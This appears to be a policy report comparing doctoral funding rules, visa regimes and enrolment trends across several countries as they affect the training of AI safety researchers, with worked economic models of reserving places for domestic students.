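Australia funds research degrees through its Research Training Program, which gives universities block grants to cover stipends and fees. The minimum full-time stipend was about A$33,500 in 2025. Domestic students, who include New Zealand citizens and Australian permanent residents, can get both kinds of support. International students can too, but a university may spend no more than 10 per cent of its grant on them.

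Australia caps the money that can go to international students, while Britain caps the number of them. International students' fees are higher, so where the grant has to cover them, a tenth of the money pays for less than a tenth of the students. Universities can add scholarships from other income. Students usually agree a topic with their supervisor, which gives someone interested in AI safety more freedom than a set project would, if the university has a suitable supervisor.

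### Duties to work or return in Singapore and China

Singapore funds foreign and Singaporean doctoral students on different terms. The Singapore International Graduate Award pays for international students to do up to four years of doctoral study at a Singaporean university and does not require them to stay afterward. The National Science Scholarship, which the government's research agency A*STAR offers to Singaporeans, lets scholars take a doctorate at a leading university abroad, but they must then work in Singapore for several years or repay the money.

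The bond protects Singapore against paying for a doctorate and then losing the graduate to an American company. Foreign students on the international award are free to leave, so it has to offer jobs and residence permits to keep them.

The China Scholarship Council pays Chinese citizens to study abroad. Students on its main doctoral scheme propose a research plan and find a foreign supervisor. The council favours subjects that serve national priorities. It pays living costs and travel, and usually expects the host university to waive tuition or find another source of funding for it. Award holders must return when their studies end and work in China for two years. Those who break the agreement must repay the award plus a 30 per cent penalty.

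These students give the host country several years of research while it spends little on their stipends, but most of them are supposed to leave when they finish, and may come back after two years. Some European universities have stopped accepting students funded only by the council. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany did so in 2023, citing concerns about academic freedom and industrial espionage. A university that wants to train Chinese AI researchers who can stay would have to pay for them itself.

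### The rules side by side

The entries below describe the main public sources of doctoral funding. Many students in each country have other funding, and students from abroad may also need a visa.

| Country | Main funding route | Who is eligible | Does the student choose the topic? | Duty to stay or return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal fellowship (NSF) | Citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Yes, within eligible fields | None |
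| United States | Research assistantship on a federal grant | Generally any nationality | Within the professor's grant | None |
| United Kingdom | UKRI studentship | Any nationality, with international students usually capped at 30 per cent of an intake | Depends on the studentship | None |
| Germany | Salaried post | Any nationality | Often within a set project | None |
| Netherlands | Salaried post | Any nationality | Usually within a set project | None |
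| Canada | Federal doctoral scholarship | Citizens, permanent residents and protected persons, with a limited share for foreign students | Yes | None |
| Australia | Research Training Program | Domestic students, with up to 10 per cent of the money for international students | Usually, with a supervisor's agreement | None |
| Singapore | Singapore International Graduate Award | International students | Within the research that supervisors offer | None |
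| Singapore | National Science Scholarship | Singaporeans | Yes, within science and engineering fields | Several years' work in Singapore |
| China | China Scholarship Council award for study abroad | Chinese citizens | Yes, with preference for national priorities | Return and work in China for two years |

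## Visa rules for doctoral students and graduates, and the enrolment counts

The US government tried to tighten almost all of its visa rules for international students and graduates in 2025 and 2026, but judges blocked several of the changes. In early December 2026, most of the older rules still applied to doctoral students, but the government had proposed fees that would make staying in the country far more expensive for graduates.

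Suppose an Indian student starts a six-year doctorate in interpretability at an American university in autumn 2027, funded by a research assistantship. She must go through several stages before she can settle in the country.

### Getting the student visa

She first applies for an F-1 visa, the standard visa for full-time students. US law limits it to people who have a residence abroad and are coming temporarily to study, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explains in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). She therefore has to present herself as planning to leave, even if her university hopes she will stay. She must also give the government her social media handles, according to ABC News' *Trump administration caps how long international students can stay in the US* (2026).

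Some applicants cannot get this far because of their nationality. On 1 January 2026 the government extended its travel ban from 19 countries to 39. Whether full or partial, the ban blocks new student visas for nationals of every listed country except Turkmenistan. People who already held visas are exempt, according to NAFSA's *Expanded Travel Ban Will Undermine US Global Leadership*.

The ban covers Iran, which has long sent many doctoral students to American engineering departments, and Nigeria, which had almost 22,000 students in the United States in 2024-25, according to Higher Ed Dive. It does not cover India or China. The government justifies the ban on security grounds. NAFSA, an association of international educators, says it takes security seriously but objects to banning entire nationalities.

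Nationals of some other countries can get only short visas, typically valid for three months and one entry, according to NAFSA's list of country restrictions. A student can stay after such a visa expires, but needs a new one to return from a trip abroad. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, many of which are held outside the United States, so these students may have to let a co-author present their papers.

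### How long the student may stay

Under the current rule, called "duration of status", international students can stay for as long as they are enrolled and meet the conditions of their visas. In July 2026, DHS tried to replace this with a final rule that would have admitted students for no more than four years. Anyone who needed longer would have had to ask the federal government for an extension. American computing doctorates usually take more than four years, so nearly every international student pursuing one would have needed at least one extension.

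A refusal could have left a university with four years of costs and no completed thesis. The rule would also have restricted transfers and changes of programme, which could have stopped a student who discovered AI safety late from moving to a university with a suitable supervisor.

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that students were exploiting a loophole by prolonging their studies and that fixed limits would let the government screen and monitor them properly. University groups replied that the government already monitors international students more closely than most other temporary visitors. Universities report on them through SEVIS, a federal database.

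A federal judge in Boston blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down on 16 November. Connolly and Rose (2026) report in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* that he found DHS had not explained how an "unreviewable, completely discretionary renewal system" would help it find fraud. According to NAFSA (2026), he also ruled that DHS had not properly considered using SEVIS instead, and that its limits on changing programmes exceeded its legal powers.

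The government can still appeal, so a student who starts in 2027 cannot be sure that the current rule will last until she reaches the four-year point in 2031.

### Internships during the degree

Many doctoral students in machine learning spend a summer at an AI company. International students often do this through Curricular Practical Training, which permits work that forms part of a degree.

The government narrowed this route in August 2026. SEVP, the office that certifies universities to host foreign students, told them in its *Guidance for Designated School Officials regarding Curricular Practical Training* (2026) that training must be an integral part of an established curriculum. An internship attached to an optional course would no longer qualify. Many students use such courses for summer internships, and the New York news site Documented reports that the change also affects PhD students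 who need extra placements for their research.

On 17 November, a court stopped the government from enforcing the guidance, according to Brown University's *Immigration Update Summary* (2026). Brown is revising its policy for spring 2027, so students planning summer internships may not yet know whether they can take them.

### Working after graduation

After finishing her doctorate, the student can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT). She could work for herself during that year, for example on a grant to do independent safety research. She cannot be unemployed for more than 90 days of it, which may be a short time to find one of the few safety jobs. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend OPT by two years, but the extension requires an employer who will supervise a training plan, so independent researchers normally cannot use it.

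In October 2026 DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later period. Three years of OPT would therefore cost $100,000 per student, or about 63 per cent of the value of a full NSF fellowship. A department with ten international graduates a year would owe $1 million for each graduating class if all ten took the full three years.

The fee is meant to reduce fraud. *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026) reports that DHS cited a television investigation that found more than 4,000 students had used shell companies to falsify employment records. DHS also said it had found 10,000 students working for "highly suspect employers". The department hopes that universities facing a fee will recommend only high-achieving students with jobs related to their degrees. Some conservative politicians want to end OPT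 altogether because they believe it takes jobs from Americans.

Dozens of universities replied that they could not afford the fee, as Alonso (2026) reports in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, argued that the fee does not separate honest institutions and students from dishonest ones. It also warned that graduates without money would lose access if universities passed on the cost.

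The fraud DHS describes is serious, but 10,000 students are only about 3 per cent of those on OPT in 2025/26. The government could check suspicious employers without charging for everyone else. A doctoral graduate with a published thesis and a job at a well-known AI company is easy to verify. A wealthy university would be especially likely to pay for such a graduate, but a poorer one might be unable to pay for anyone.

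The proposal is not in force, and students whose OPT is approved before a fee takes effect would not pay it. The public comment period closed on 9 November with nearly 9,000 comments, which DHS must consider before it issues a final rule.

### The H-1B visa

To stay longer, the graduate would usually need an H-1B visa, which her employer must apply for. Companies compete for these visas under a cap of 85,000 a year. Universities and some nonprofit and government research organisations are exempt.

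Employers registered for about 344,000 H-1B visas in 2025, roughly four for every visa available, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump administration moves to impose more than $100,000 fee*. Registrations were down from 759,000 in 2023. The US government has moved to favour better-paid workers, which could help applicants hired by large AI companies and hurt those hired by small safety organisations.

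In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) later said that the fee applied only to applications for workers outside the country. It would not have applied to a graduate changing from a student visa to an H-1B inside the United States.

Courts have disagreed about the fee. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports in *Visa and immigration policy* that a judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but another in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused to restore the fee in July, and USCIS agreed to stop collecting it, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026). The president renewed the fee for another year on 18 September, and a judge in a third case issued an injunction against it on 30 September. DHS has suspended the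 fee while the litigation continues.

A newer proposal would affect more graduates. In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 for every application under the cap. The legal briefing *DHS Proposes New $103,265 H-1B Fee* explains that employers would have to pay it even for workers already in the United States. Universities and some nonprofit research organisations would remain exempt.

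DHS says the fee would help cover the cost of running the immigration system across four government departments. AIP expects legal challenges because the law limits immigration fees to the cost of providing services, and DHS is interpreting that cost unusually broadly. AIP also reports that the Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration, which represents university leaders, argued that the fee would weaken the route from education to work.

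If both proposals took effect, keeping one graduate through three years of OPT and then on an H-1B at a company would cost $203,265 in new fees. The university would pay the first $100,000 and the employer the rest. A leading AI company might pay its share for a researcher it badly wanted, but a start-up that tests models for dangerous behaviour might not be able to afford it. Some graduates would probably take university jobs to avoid the H-1B fee, which would help academic safety groups but could give the graduates less access to the most capable models.

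A graduate with an excellent research record may be able to get an O-1 visa instead. The O-1 is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual cap, but a new PhD may not have enough published work or recognition to qualify.

### Permanent residence

A green card, which grants permanent residence, would let the graduate change jobs freely or work independently. The law limits the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people from any one country, so Indian applicants can wait many years. During that time, the graduate would usually need an employer to keep sponsoring her temporary visa.

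People already in the United States have usually been able to apply for permanent residence without leaving. In May 2026, USCIS announced in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’ Only in Extraordinary Circumstances* that temporary visitors would generally have to apply from their home countries. It retreated from parts of this a week later, and lawyers still had no clear guidance on how officers would implement the policy, according to Brooks, LaMorticella and colleagues in *USCIS Policy Memorandum Impacting Adjustment of Status Applications*. People can still apply from inside the country, but Brown University expects officers to examine their applications more strictly.

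The policy could be especially hard on citizens of the 75 countries for which the State Department has paused immigrant visas. In April 2026 these included Brazil, Pakistan and Russia, but not India or China. If USCIS told a Pakistani researcher to apply from Pakistan, she could leave her job to do so, only for the consulate not to issue the visa.

USCIS had also stopped processing applications, including those for OPT, from citizens of travel-ban countries who were already in the United States. A court ended that pause in June 2026, but backlogs may still delay decisions.

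The rules that would affect the student at each stage stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Stage | In force | Blocked or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | F-1 visa, with a travel ban on 39 countries | None of the changes described above |
| Length of stay | As long as the student is enrolled and follows the rules | A court struck down the four-year limit, but the government may appeal |
| Internships | Work that forms part of the degree | A court stopped enforcement of the August guidance |
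| First jobs | One year of OPT, plus two years in science and technology fields | Proposed fees of $70,000 and $30,000 |
| H-1B | 85,000 visas a year for employers under the cap | Courts blocked the $100,000 fee, and DHS has proposed one of $103,265 |
| Permanent residence | Applications from inside the country remain possible | USCIS has signalled stricter treatment but has not made its policy clear |

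### The same steps in Britain

An Indian student who chose a British doctorate would probably need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before applying for a visa. This security check covers many advanced science and computing courses. It is free but can take several weeks, and a late application can delay the start of a funded place. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries do not need it.

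Britain also introduced a "visa brake" in March 2026. It stopped issuing student visas to applicants from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan, because many people from those countries had claimed asylum after arriving to study. An applicant from one of these countries can therefore win a UKRI studentship and still be unable to take it up.

Britain offers most doctoral graduates a simpler way to stay than the United States does. A PhD graduate can get a Graduate visa for three years without a job offer or an employer's sponsorship. People with a lower degree who apply from January 2027 will get only 18 months. The visa would suit a PhD graduate who wants to do independent safety research or work for a very small organisation.

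She could then move to a Skilled Worker visa, which requires a sponsoring employer, or a Global Talent visa, which does not. The Global Talent visa is for leading or promising researchers. It lasts up to five years and can lead to settlement after three. A researcher can qualify through work on an approved research grant, so a postdoctoral post at a university can be enough.

The main disadvantage is the upfront cost. Students already pay almost £5,000 for their first visa and health surcharge. A three-year Graduate visa costs about £4,000 more, and a five-year Global Talent visa about £6,000, mostly because the health surcharge for workers is £1,035 a year. The proposed American fees are much higher, but in Britain the researcher usually has to pay unless an employer offers to.

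Most British study visas are for taught courses. The Home Office granted about 414,000 study visas to students in the year to June 2025, 4 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Visas for their partners and children fell by 81 per cent, after a 2024 rule change stopped most master's students from bringing their families. Doctoral students can still bring theirs, which may matter to people who start a PhD in their late twenties or thirties.

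### Countries making it easier to come

Canada has cut its overall number of international students, but since January 2026 it has exempted master's and doctoral students at public universities from its cap on study permits. The government also aims to process applications from doctoral students and their families within two weeks.

In October 2025, China created a K visa for young science and technology graduates, who do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer to apply. It may attract some researchers who have few choices elsewhere, but the government has said little about whether holders can take ordinary jobs. The language barrier and political restrictions are likely to put off some safety researchers, particularly those who want to study government use of AI.

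### What the American totals hide

The most widely used count of international students in the United States is Open Doors, which the Institute of International Education (IIE) publishes each year. The total for 2025/26 was 1,146,163, down 3 per cent (IIE, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*, 2026). The number of new students fell much faster, by 18 per cent, from 277,118 to 228,123 (Nair, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*, 2026).

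The total fell only slightly, in part because Open Doors counts people on OPT, most of whom have already graduated. Their number rose by 14 per cent to 335,785. Without them, the number of international students would have fallen by about 8 per cent. The effect was clearest among Indian students, whose total fell by only 6 per cent while the number enrolled on graduate courses fell by 34 per cent. More than half of the Indian students counted were on OPT.

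This growth in OPT came from large classes that started several years ago. As smaller classes graduate, OPT numbers are likely to fall too, even if the government never introduces its fee.

Preliminary figures for autumn 2026 show a further decline. In IIE's survey of more than 800 universities and colleges, international enrolment fell by 9 per cent and new enrolment by 15 per cent, according to CBS News' *Fewer foreign students studying at U.S. universities due to Trump administration policies*. The survey covers only some institutions, but if the 15 per cent fall held nationally, new enrolment would be about 30 per cent lower than two years earlier.

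### Why doctoral numbers rose

Doctoral enrolment rose by 3 per cent in 2025/26, while master's enrolment fell by 22 per cent. The doctoral total covers five or six entry years, so it changes slowly, and it can rise without an increase in the number of international students starting doctorates if the entering class is slightly larger than the graduating one.

A hypothetical group of departments with a five-year doctorate shows how this can happen. Their smallest class entered in autumn 2020, during the pandemic, and was in its final year in 2024/25.

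| Academic year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 70 | 455 |
| 2025/26 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 470 |
| 2026/27 | 72 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 452 |

In 2025/26 the total in this example rises by 3 per cent, although the number of new students falls by 15 per cent. By 2026/27 the number of new students has fallen by 28 per cent in two years, while the total is almost unchanged. Most master's courses last no more than two years, so a fall in applications reduces their totals much sooner.

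Doctoral entry may also have held up better because most of these students have funding. A master's student often borrows for tuition and expects to repay the loan by working in the United States, so the degree can become a bad investment if she might not be allowed to work there. A doctoral student has a stipend and usually pays no tuition, so she risks less money by coming, although she still gives up several years of higher earnings.

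Universities can also replace doctoral applicants who turn them down. If a department has funding for ten students and three choose Canada, it can make offers to the next three on its list. The enrolment count stays the same, but the new students may be weaker. But if professors lose grants, departments have fewer places to offer, whatever the visa rules are.

Counts of new computer science doctoral students would show more than the national totals do. Open Doors recorded 286,168 international students in mathematics and computer science in 2025/26, but that figure combines all levels of study. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey covers new doctoral students in North American computing departments, and its results for autumn 2026 are due in 2027. The survey does not count AI safety students separately, so a fall in international students starting safety doctorates would first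 appear in the admissions records of the few research groups that train them.

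## What economic reasoning predicts when places are reserved for domestic students

Reserving doctoral places for domestic students makes a centre's graduates more likely to stay in the country, but the centre chooses from fewer applicants and so may admit less able students. Whether this adds to national capacity depends on which effect is larger.

### Reasons to reserve places

Taxpayers pay for much of doctoral training. *Do Foreign Students Crowd Out Native Students from Graduate Programs?* (Borjas, 2004) describes American graduate education as highly subsidised for foreign and native students alike. It seems fair that taxpayers should benefit from what they fund, and this supports reserved places only if the benefit comes mainly from graduates who live in the country afterwards. If much of it comes from the research that students do during the doctorate, a foreign student benefits taxpayers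 in the same way as a domestic one.

A host country can also share the cost without excluding anyone. *Financing Higher Education when Students and Graduates are Internationally Mobile* (Gérard and Uebelmesser, 2014) analyses how to divide this cost between graduates and taxpayers, and then between the taxpayers of different countries. A host country could, for example, ask graduates who leave to repay part of their funding.

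Domestic graduates are also more likely to stay, since they usually have family nearby and need no visa. Reserving places for them on these grounds assumes that the gap in stay rates is large and will last. Part of the gap comes from the government's own visa rules. According to the American Institute of Physics, 82 per cent of the international students who earned American physics and astronomy doctorates in 2023 and 2024 and stayed in the country used Optional Practical Training, a temporary work permit for foreign graduates. A government that makes such permits expensive lowers the chance that foreign graduates stay, and so makes reserving places look more sensible.

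Some jobs require a security clearance that foreigners may be unable to get. For example, testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon can involve classified information. This is a reason to reserve places for domestic students only if too few of them would otherwise graduate with the right skills. A government that needs 30 cleared testers could reserve enough places to train them and leave the rest open to everyone. Even in defence, the United States relies heavily on foreigners with advanced degrees, according to a 2025 review by Amy Nice quoted in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

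Finally, a domestic supply of researchers could survive a sudden fall in immigration. The Association of American Universities reports that the United States issued a third fewer visas to international students in 2025. It also reports a 15 per cent fall in doctoral admissions at major research universities, which it attributes to uncertainty about federal funding. Reserved places protect a country against a fall in visas but not against uncertain funding, because domestic students need stipends too.

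### What a smaller pool costs

The case against reserving places is that the centre loses strong applicants and may leave places empty. This argument rests on the assumptions that foreign applicants are about as good as domestic ones and that the centre can tell who is best.

Suppose a centre has ten places, 40 domestic applicants and 200 international ones. Suppose also that ability follows the same bell curve in both groups and that the centre ranks everyone correctly. The standard deviation measures how widely ability is spread, and about one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.

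If only domestic students can apply, the centre takes the top quarter of them. The average ability of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of applicants above it. The cut-off for the top quarter is 0.67, where the curve's height is 0.318, so the average is 0.318 / 0.25 = 1.27. The same calculation works for the other rules.

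| Rule | Who gets in | Average ability, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic students only | Top 10 of 40 | 1.27 |
| 30 per cent cap | Top 7 of 40 domestic and top 3 of 200 international | 1.79 |
| Open entry | Top 10 of 240 | 2.14 |

The cap's figure combines seven domestic students who average 1.47 with three international students who average 2.53. (In pools this small the true averages are slightly lower, at about 1.24, 1.74 and 2.12.)

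Under the cap, the centre gets about 60 per cent of the gain from open entry while filling only three of its ten places from abroad, because those three students are the best of a large group. Under open entry, an average of only one or two of the ten students would be domestic, which many governments would find hard to defend.

Some places go unfilled if the centre sets a minimum standard. If it requires applicants to be at least one standard deviation above the mean, about six of the 40 domestic applicants will qualify. A domestic-only centre would then leave four places unfilled, while a centre with a 30 per cent cap would leave one.

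### Why the real gain is probably smaller

Admissions panels have to infer ability from grades, references and an interview, and may find it especially hard to judge a degree from an unfamiliar university. If the panel's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, where 1 is perfect, all three averages halve. Open entry then improves average ability by 0.43 standard deviations instead of 0.87.

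The two applicant pools may also differ in average strength. If international applicants were on average half a standard deviation weaker, the cap would produce an average of 1.64 and open entry 1.76. Both would still exceed 1.27, but about three-quarters of the gain from open entry would come from the first three international places. International applicants could instead be stronger on average, since people who apply abroad may be unusually ambitious. Some of the best applicants will also turn the centre down for a better offer.

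Most importantly, ability only partly determines research output. A brilliant student with a poor supervisor and little computing power may produce less than a good one in a strong group. In AI safety, a student also has to want to work on the problem for years, and grades are a poor measure of that motivation. But a few researchers often produce a large share of a field's important results, so a modest difference in ability could lead to a big difference in output. Nobody has measured how ability relates to output in safety research.

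### Adding the chance of staying

A graduate's expected contribution to national capacity is their expected output multiplied by the chance that they stay in the country. If 60 per cent of international graduates and 90 per cent of domestic ones stay, an international candidate is expected to contribute more only if their expected output is more than 1.5 times the domestic candidate's (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

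These chances of staying are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. The table gives the output at which an international candidate breaks even with a domestic candidate whose output is 1.

| Domestic chance of staying | International chance 40% | International chance 60% | International chance 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 1.17 | 0.88 |

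In the bottom-right corner, international graduates are more likely to stay than domestic ones, so the country gains from funding an international candidate even if that candidate is slightly less productive. This could happen in a country whose own graduates often leave for American companies.

In the selection example, the 30 per cent cap excludes an international applicant about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and admits a domestic applicant about 1.0 above it. If the international applicant has a 60 per cent chance of staying in the country and the domestic applicant has a 90 per cent chance, raising the cap by one place would help national capacity only if the gap of 1.1 standard deviations meant that the international applicant would produce at least 50 per cent more. If the panel's ranking is as noisy as assumed above, the expected gap is only about 0.55 standard deviations,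 and a 50 per cent difference in output is harder to believe.

The break-even falls if the calculation includes work done during the doctorate. Suppose each doctorate takes four years, and graduates who stay work in the country for another ten. The domestic student's expected total is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 years and the international student's is 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, so the international student needs 1.3 times the domestic student's yearly output to break even.

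The formula also assumes that a graduate's chance of staying is unrelated to their ability. If the best foreign graduates were more likely to leave, the country would keep less than the formula predicts. In the United States the opposite seems true, though the difference is small. Shvadron and colleagues found that scientists who stayed for at least five years published 2.5 per cent more papers in that time than those who left. They could not rule out that working in the United States caused the difference.

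### When crowding out must happen

If the number of places is fixed and suitable domestic applicants are waiting, each international student admitted takes a place from a domestic student. Borjas calls this the simplest case of crowding out. It fits a British centre with money for exactly ten studentships. If no suitable domestic applicant is waiting, the international student fills a place that would have stayed empty.

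Over a longer period, the number of places can change. Universities can use the surplus from international students' fees to fund more places. Research students also help professors publish, which can help the professors win grants that pay for more students. Bound, Turner and Walsh (2009) point out in *Internationalization of U.S. Doctorate Education* that the supply of American doctoral places depends on public research funding as well as on the number of applicants. According to Bound and Turner, growing demand from abroad led American programmes to expand in many science and engineering fields.

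Economists express the result as the change in domestic enrolment when a university admits one more foreign student. A value of −1 means the foreign student displaces one domestic student. Zero means the department grows by one, and a positive value means domestic enrolment rises too, which economists call crowding in. Borjas counts only an actual fall in domestic enrolment as crowding out. If a department would have admitted ten more domestic students but admitted only six more because of competition from abroad, he would not count the other four as crowded out.

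It is unclear how much fees matter. An early draft, *The Impact of International Students on U.S. Graduate Education* (Shih, 2015), found no evidence that foreign students' fees subsidised native students. The published version, *Do international students crowd-out or cross-subsidize Americans in higher education?* (Shih, 2017), links the rise in domestic enrolment to such a subsidy. The data include master's and professional students, who often pay their own way, whereas a doctoral student on a stipend and a fee waiver costs the university money. The fee argument therefore applies to funded AI safety doctorates only indirectly, when a department uses income from its master's courses to support them.

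Crowding out can also happen through the job market. If many foreign graduates stay and compete for the same jobs, pay in the field may fall and domestic students may choose other fields. Borjas argues that foreign students may still come, because they compare American pay with lower pay at home and value the visa as a way into the United States. In *The Labor Market Impact of High-Skill Immigration*, Borjas found that an influx of foreign students into a doctoral field lowered the earnings of people who graduated in it at about the same time.

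This matters less for AI safety than for a field with few employers outside universities. Safety graduates can usually work elsewhere in machine learning, and a few dozen more of them would hardly change pay across the AI industry. They could still make the small number of safety jobs harder to get.

### Competing with industry pay

A domestic computer science graduate can usually take a well-paid job immediately, so a centre that reserves places for these graduates has to compete with local employers. British stipends are free of income tax, so at current tax rates UKRI's minimum of £21,805 leaves a student with about as much as a salary of £25,400, before pension contributions and student loan repayments. The TechExpert stipend of £31,805 is equivalent to a salary of about £39,300, which may match an ordinary entry-level job but is far below what leading AI companies pay.

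Higher stipends should attract more domestic applicants. In the selection example, doubling their number from 40 to 80 would raise the average ability of a domestic-only intake from 1.27 to 1.65. The centre would need about 108 domestic applicants to match the 1.79 it gets with a 30 per cent cap and no pay rise. But the new applicants might be better than the existing ones if they would otherwise have gone to industry.

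A pay rise is expensive because it also goes to students who would have come anyway. Suppose a centre can fill only eight of its ten places with home students, and an extra £10,000 each would fill the other two. The rise costs £100,000 a year, or £50,000 for each additional student. With the ordinary stipend and fee included, each additional student costs about £77,000. If the centre instead gave the two places to international students and paid the fee gap at Warwick's rates, each would cost between £47,000 and £55,000.

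The comparison changes when some graduates are expected to leave. If domestic graduates have a 90 per cent chance of staying and international graduates have a 60 per cent chance, the yearly cost per graduate expected to stay is about £86,000 with the higher stipend and £78,000 to £92,000 with international recruitment. The higher stipend might also help the first eight students finish their doctorates, which would make it the better option.

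### When there are too few supervisors

Neither stipends nor eligibility rules will increase the number of students if nobody is available to supervise more of them. A department with four safety supervisors who can each take two new students a year can admit eight, even if it has money for twelve. As long as at least eight suitable domestic students apply, allowing international students to compete changes who is admitted but not how many.

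AI safety is a young field, so this limit may be reached sooner than in older parts of computer science. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) identifies access to technical talent as the main bottleneck in safety work, and notes that few organisations outside the leading AI companies and some academic groups can carry out difficult projects. The paper explores whether IT consulting firms could supply more researchers and engineers. Their experienced staff could add to national capacity without taking doctoral places, but might not be able to supervise doctoral students.

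A graduate who stays in the country, gets a university post and takes on one doctoral student a year will have taken on ten after a decade. The stay rate therefore matters more than the break-even formula implies, particularly for the graduates most likely to become academics. Shih also found that departments' faculty numbers tended to grow with foreign enrolment, though this growth could take years in a field with few senior people to hire.

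### Safety research that everyone can use

A graduate who leaves may keep producing research that helps the country that trained them. If a Brazilian student finishes a doctorate in London, moves to São Paulo and develops a better way to detect deception in language models, British researchers can use it as soon as it is published.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) argues that knowledge from safety research, including advances in interpretability, often fits this description. The specialists, money and computing power needed to produce that knowledge are not public goods, since a researcher who works in Toronto is not available to a laboratory in Edinburgh.

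Countries may compete to develop AI while sharing safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which are rivals but cooperate on aviation safety. It argues that some safety advances give a competitor very little advantage.

Suppose a graduate who leaves is worth half as much to the country as one who stays. With the original chances of staying, a domestic graduate's expected value is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and an international graduate's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The international candidate then needs to be only about 1.2 times as productive as the domestic one to break even, rather than 1.5 times.

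There is some evidence about how much a country still benefits from scientists it trained after they leave. Shvadron and colleagues looked at patents that cite the work of scientists who trained in the United States and later left. American organisations owned about 70 per cent of the patents citing work from before the move and about 50 per cent of those citing work from afterwards. So the United States still benefited a great deal, but emigration reduced its use of the research.

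A smaller country should expect to keep less. The United States has a very large technology industry that can use research from anywhere, and its organisations account for about half of patent citations to foreign science in general. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, which is more likely to result in a published test or a change to how a company trains its models. The value of a graduate who leaves also depends on the new job. A graduate who joins a company that keeps its safety methods secret contributes little to anyone else, and may help a rival build more capable systems.

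Governments that share research are also tempted to free-ride, which means using other countries' research without paying for any. If every government waits for the others, they will all train too few safety researchers. Reserving places for domestic students does nothing to solve this problem, and can make it worse if a good student is turned away and has no other route into the field.

### Why a country needs its own experts

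Published research is of limited use to a country where nobody can understand it. *Modelling science as a contribution good* (2014) argues that people generally have to become scientists to use scientific knowledge, partly because papers leave out practical know-how. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen's 2023 review, *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, found that education and a country's own research were key to benefiting from foreign research.

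The economist Keith Pavitt argues in *National policies for technical change* (1996) that the main economic benefit of basic research is the skill of the people who do it rather than the information they publish, and that this benefit tends to stay near them. Shvadron and colleagues' patent data fit this view. After scientists moved abroad, their new country's share of patent citations to their work rose from about 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

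Even countries without a leading AI company need people who can advise ministers on AI safety, test models and judge whether a company's safety evidence is good. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes how such countries can still influence the way companies deploy models and what developers have to demonstrate. A regulator who cannot tell a sound test from a misleading one will struggle to use that influence. Some of the work involves confidential access to models, so officials cannot rely on researchers elsewhere to publish the results.

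A country with no safety experts would gain far more from its first 20 than a country with 500 would gain from another 20. A government might therefore want to guarantee a minimum number of people who are very likely to stay, and choose the rest mainly on expected output. Reserving some places is one way to reach that minimum, but foreign graduates can also do most safety work if their visas let them stay. Only posts that require citizenship or high-level clearance would exclude them, and some could later qualify for these posts by becoming citizens.

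## Natural experiments: what happened when funding or visas changed

UKRI opened its full studentships to students from any country in 2021. Within a year, the number of new students from outside the UK and the EU rose from 345 to 1,020. The number of new UK students fell from 4,815 in 2018-19 to 3,420 in 2021-22, and Times Higher Education concluded that international applicants were increasingly displacing domestic ones.

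The figures only partly support this conclusion. UKRI was also funding fewer students overall, and most of that decline came before the rule changed.

### How much of the British fall came from fewer places

UKRI's total intake fell from 6,835 in 2018-19 to 5,580 in 2021-22, and the share who were UK students fell from 70.4 to 61.3 per cent. If that share had not changed, the smaller intake would have reduced the number of UK students starting by 884, to 3,931. The fall in their share reduced it by another 511, to 3,420.

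The same calculation works for 2022-23, when the provisional figures showed 4,900 new students, 2,840 of them from the UK.

| | 2018-19 to 2021-22 | 2018-19 to 2022-23 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in new UK students | 1,395 | 1,975 |
| From fewer places overall | 884 | 1,363 |
| From a smaller share of places | 511 | 612 |

By this method, the reduction in places accounts for 63 per cent of the fall by 2021-22 and 69 per cent by 2022-23. Applying the drop in share to the larger 2018-19 intake instead lowers these figures to 55 and 57 per cent. Either way, UK students lost more places because fewer were available than because of the change in who received them.

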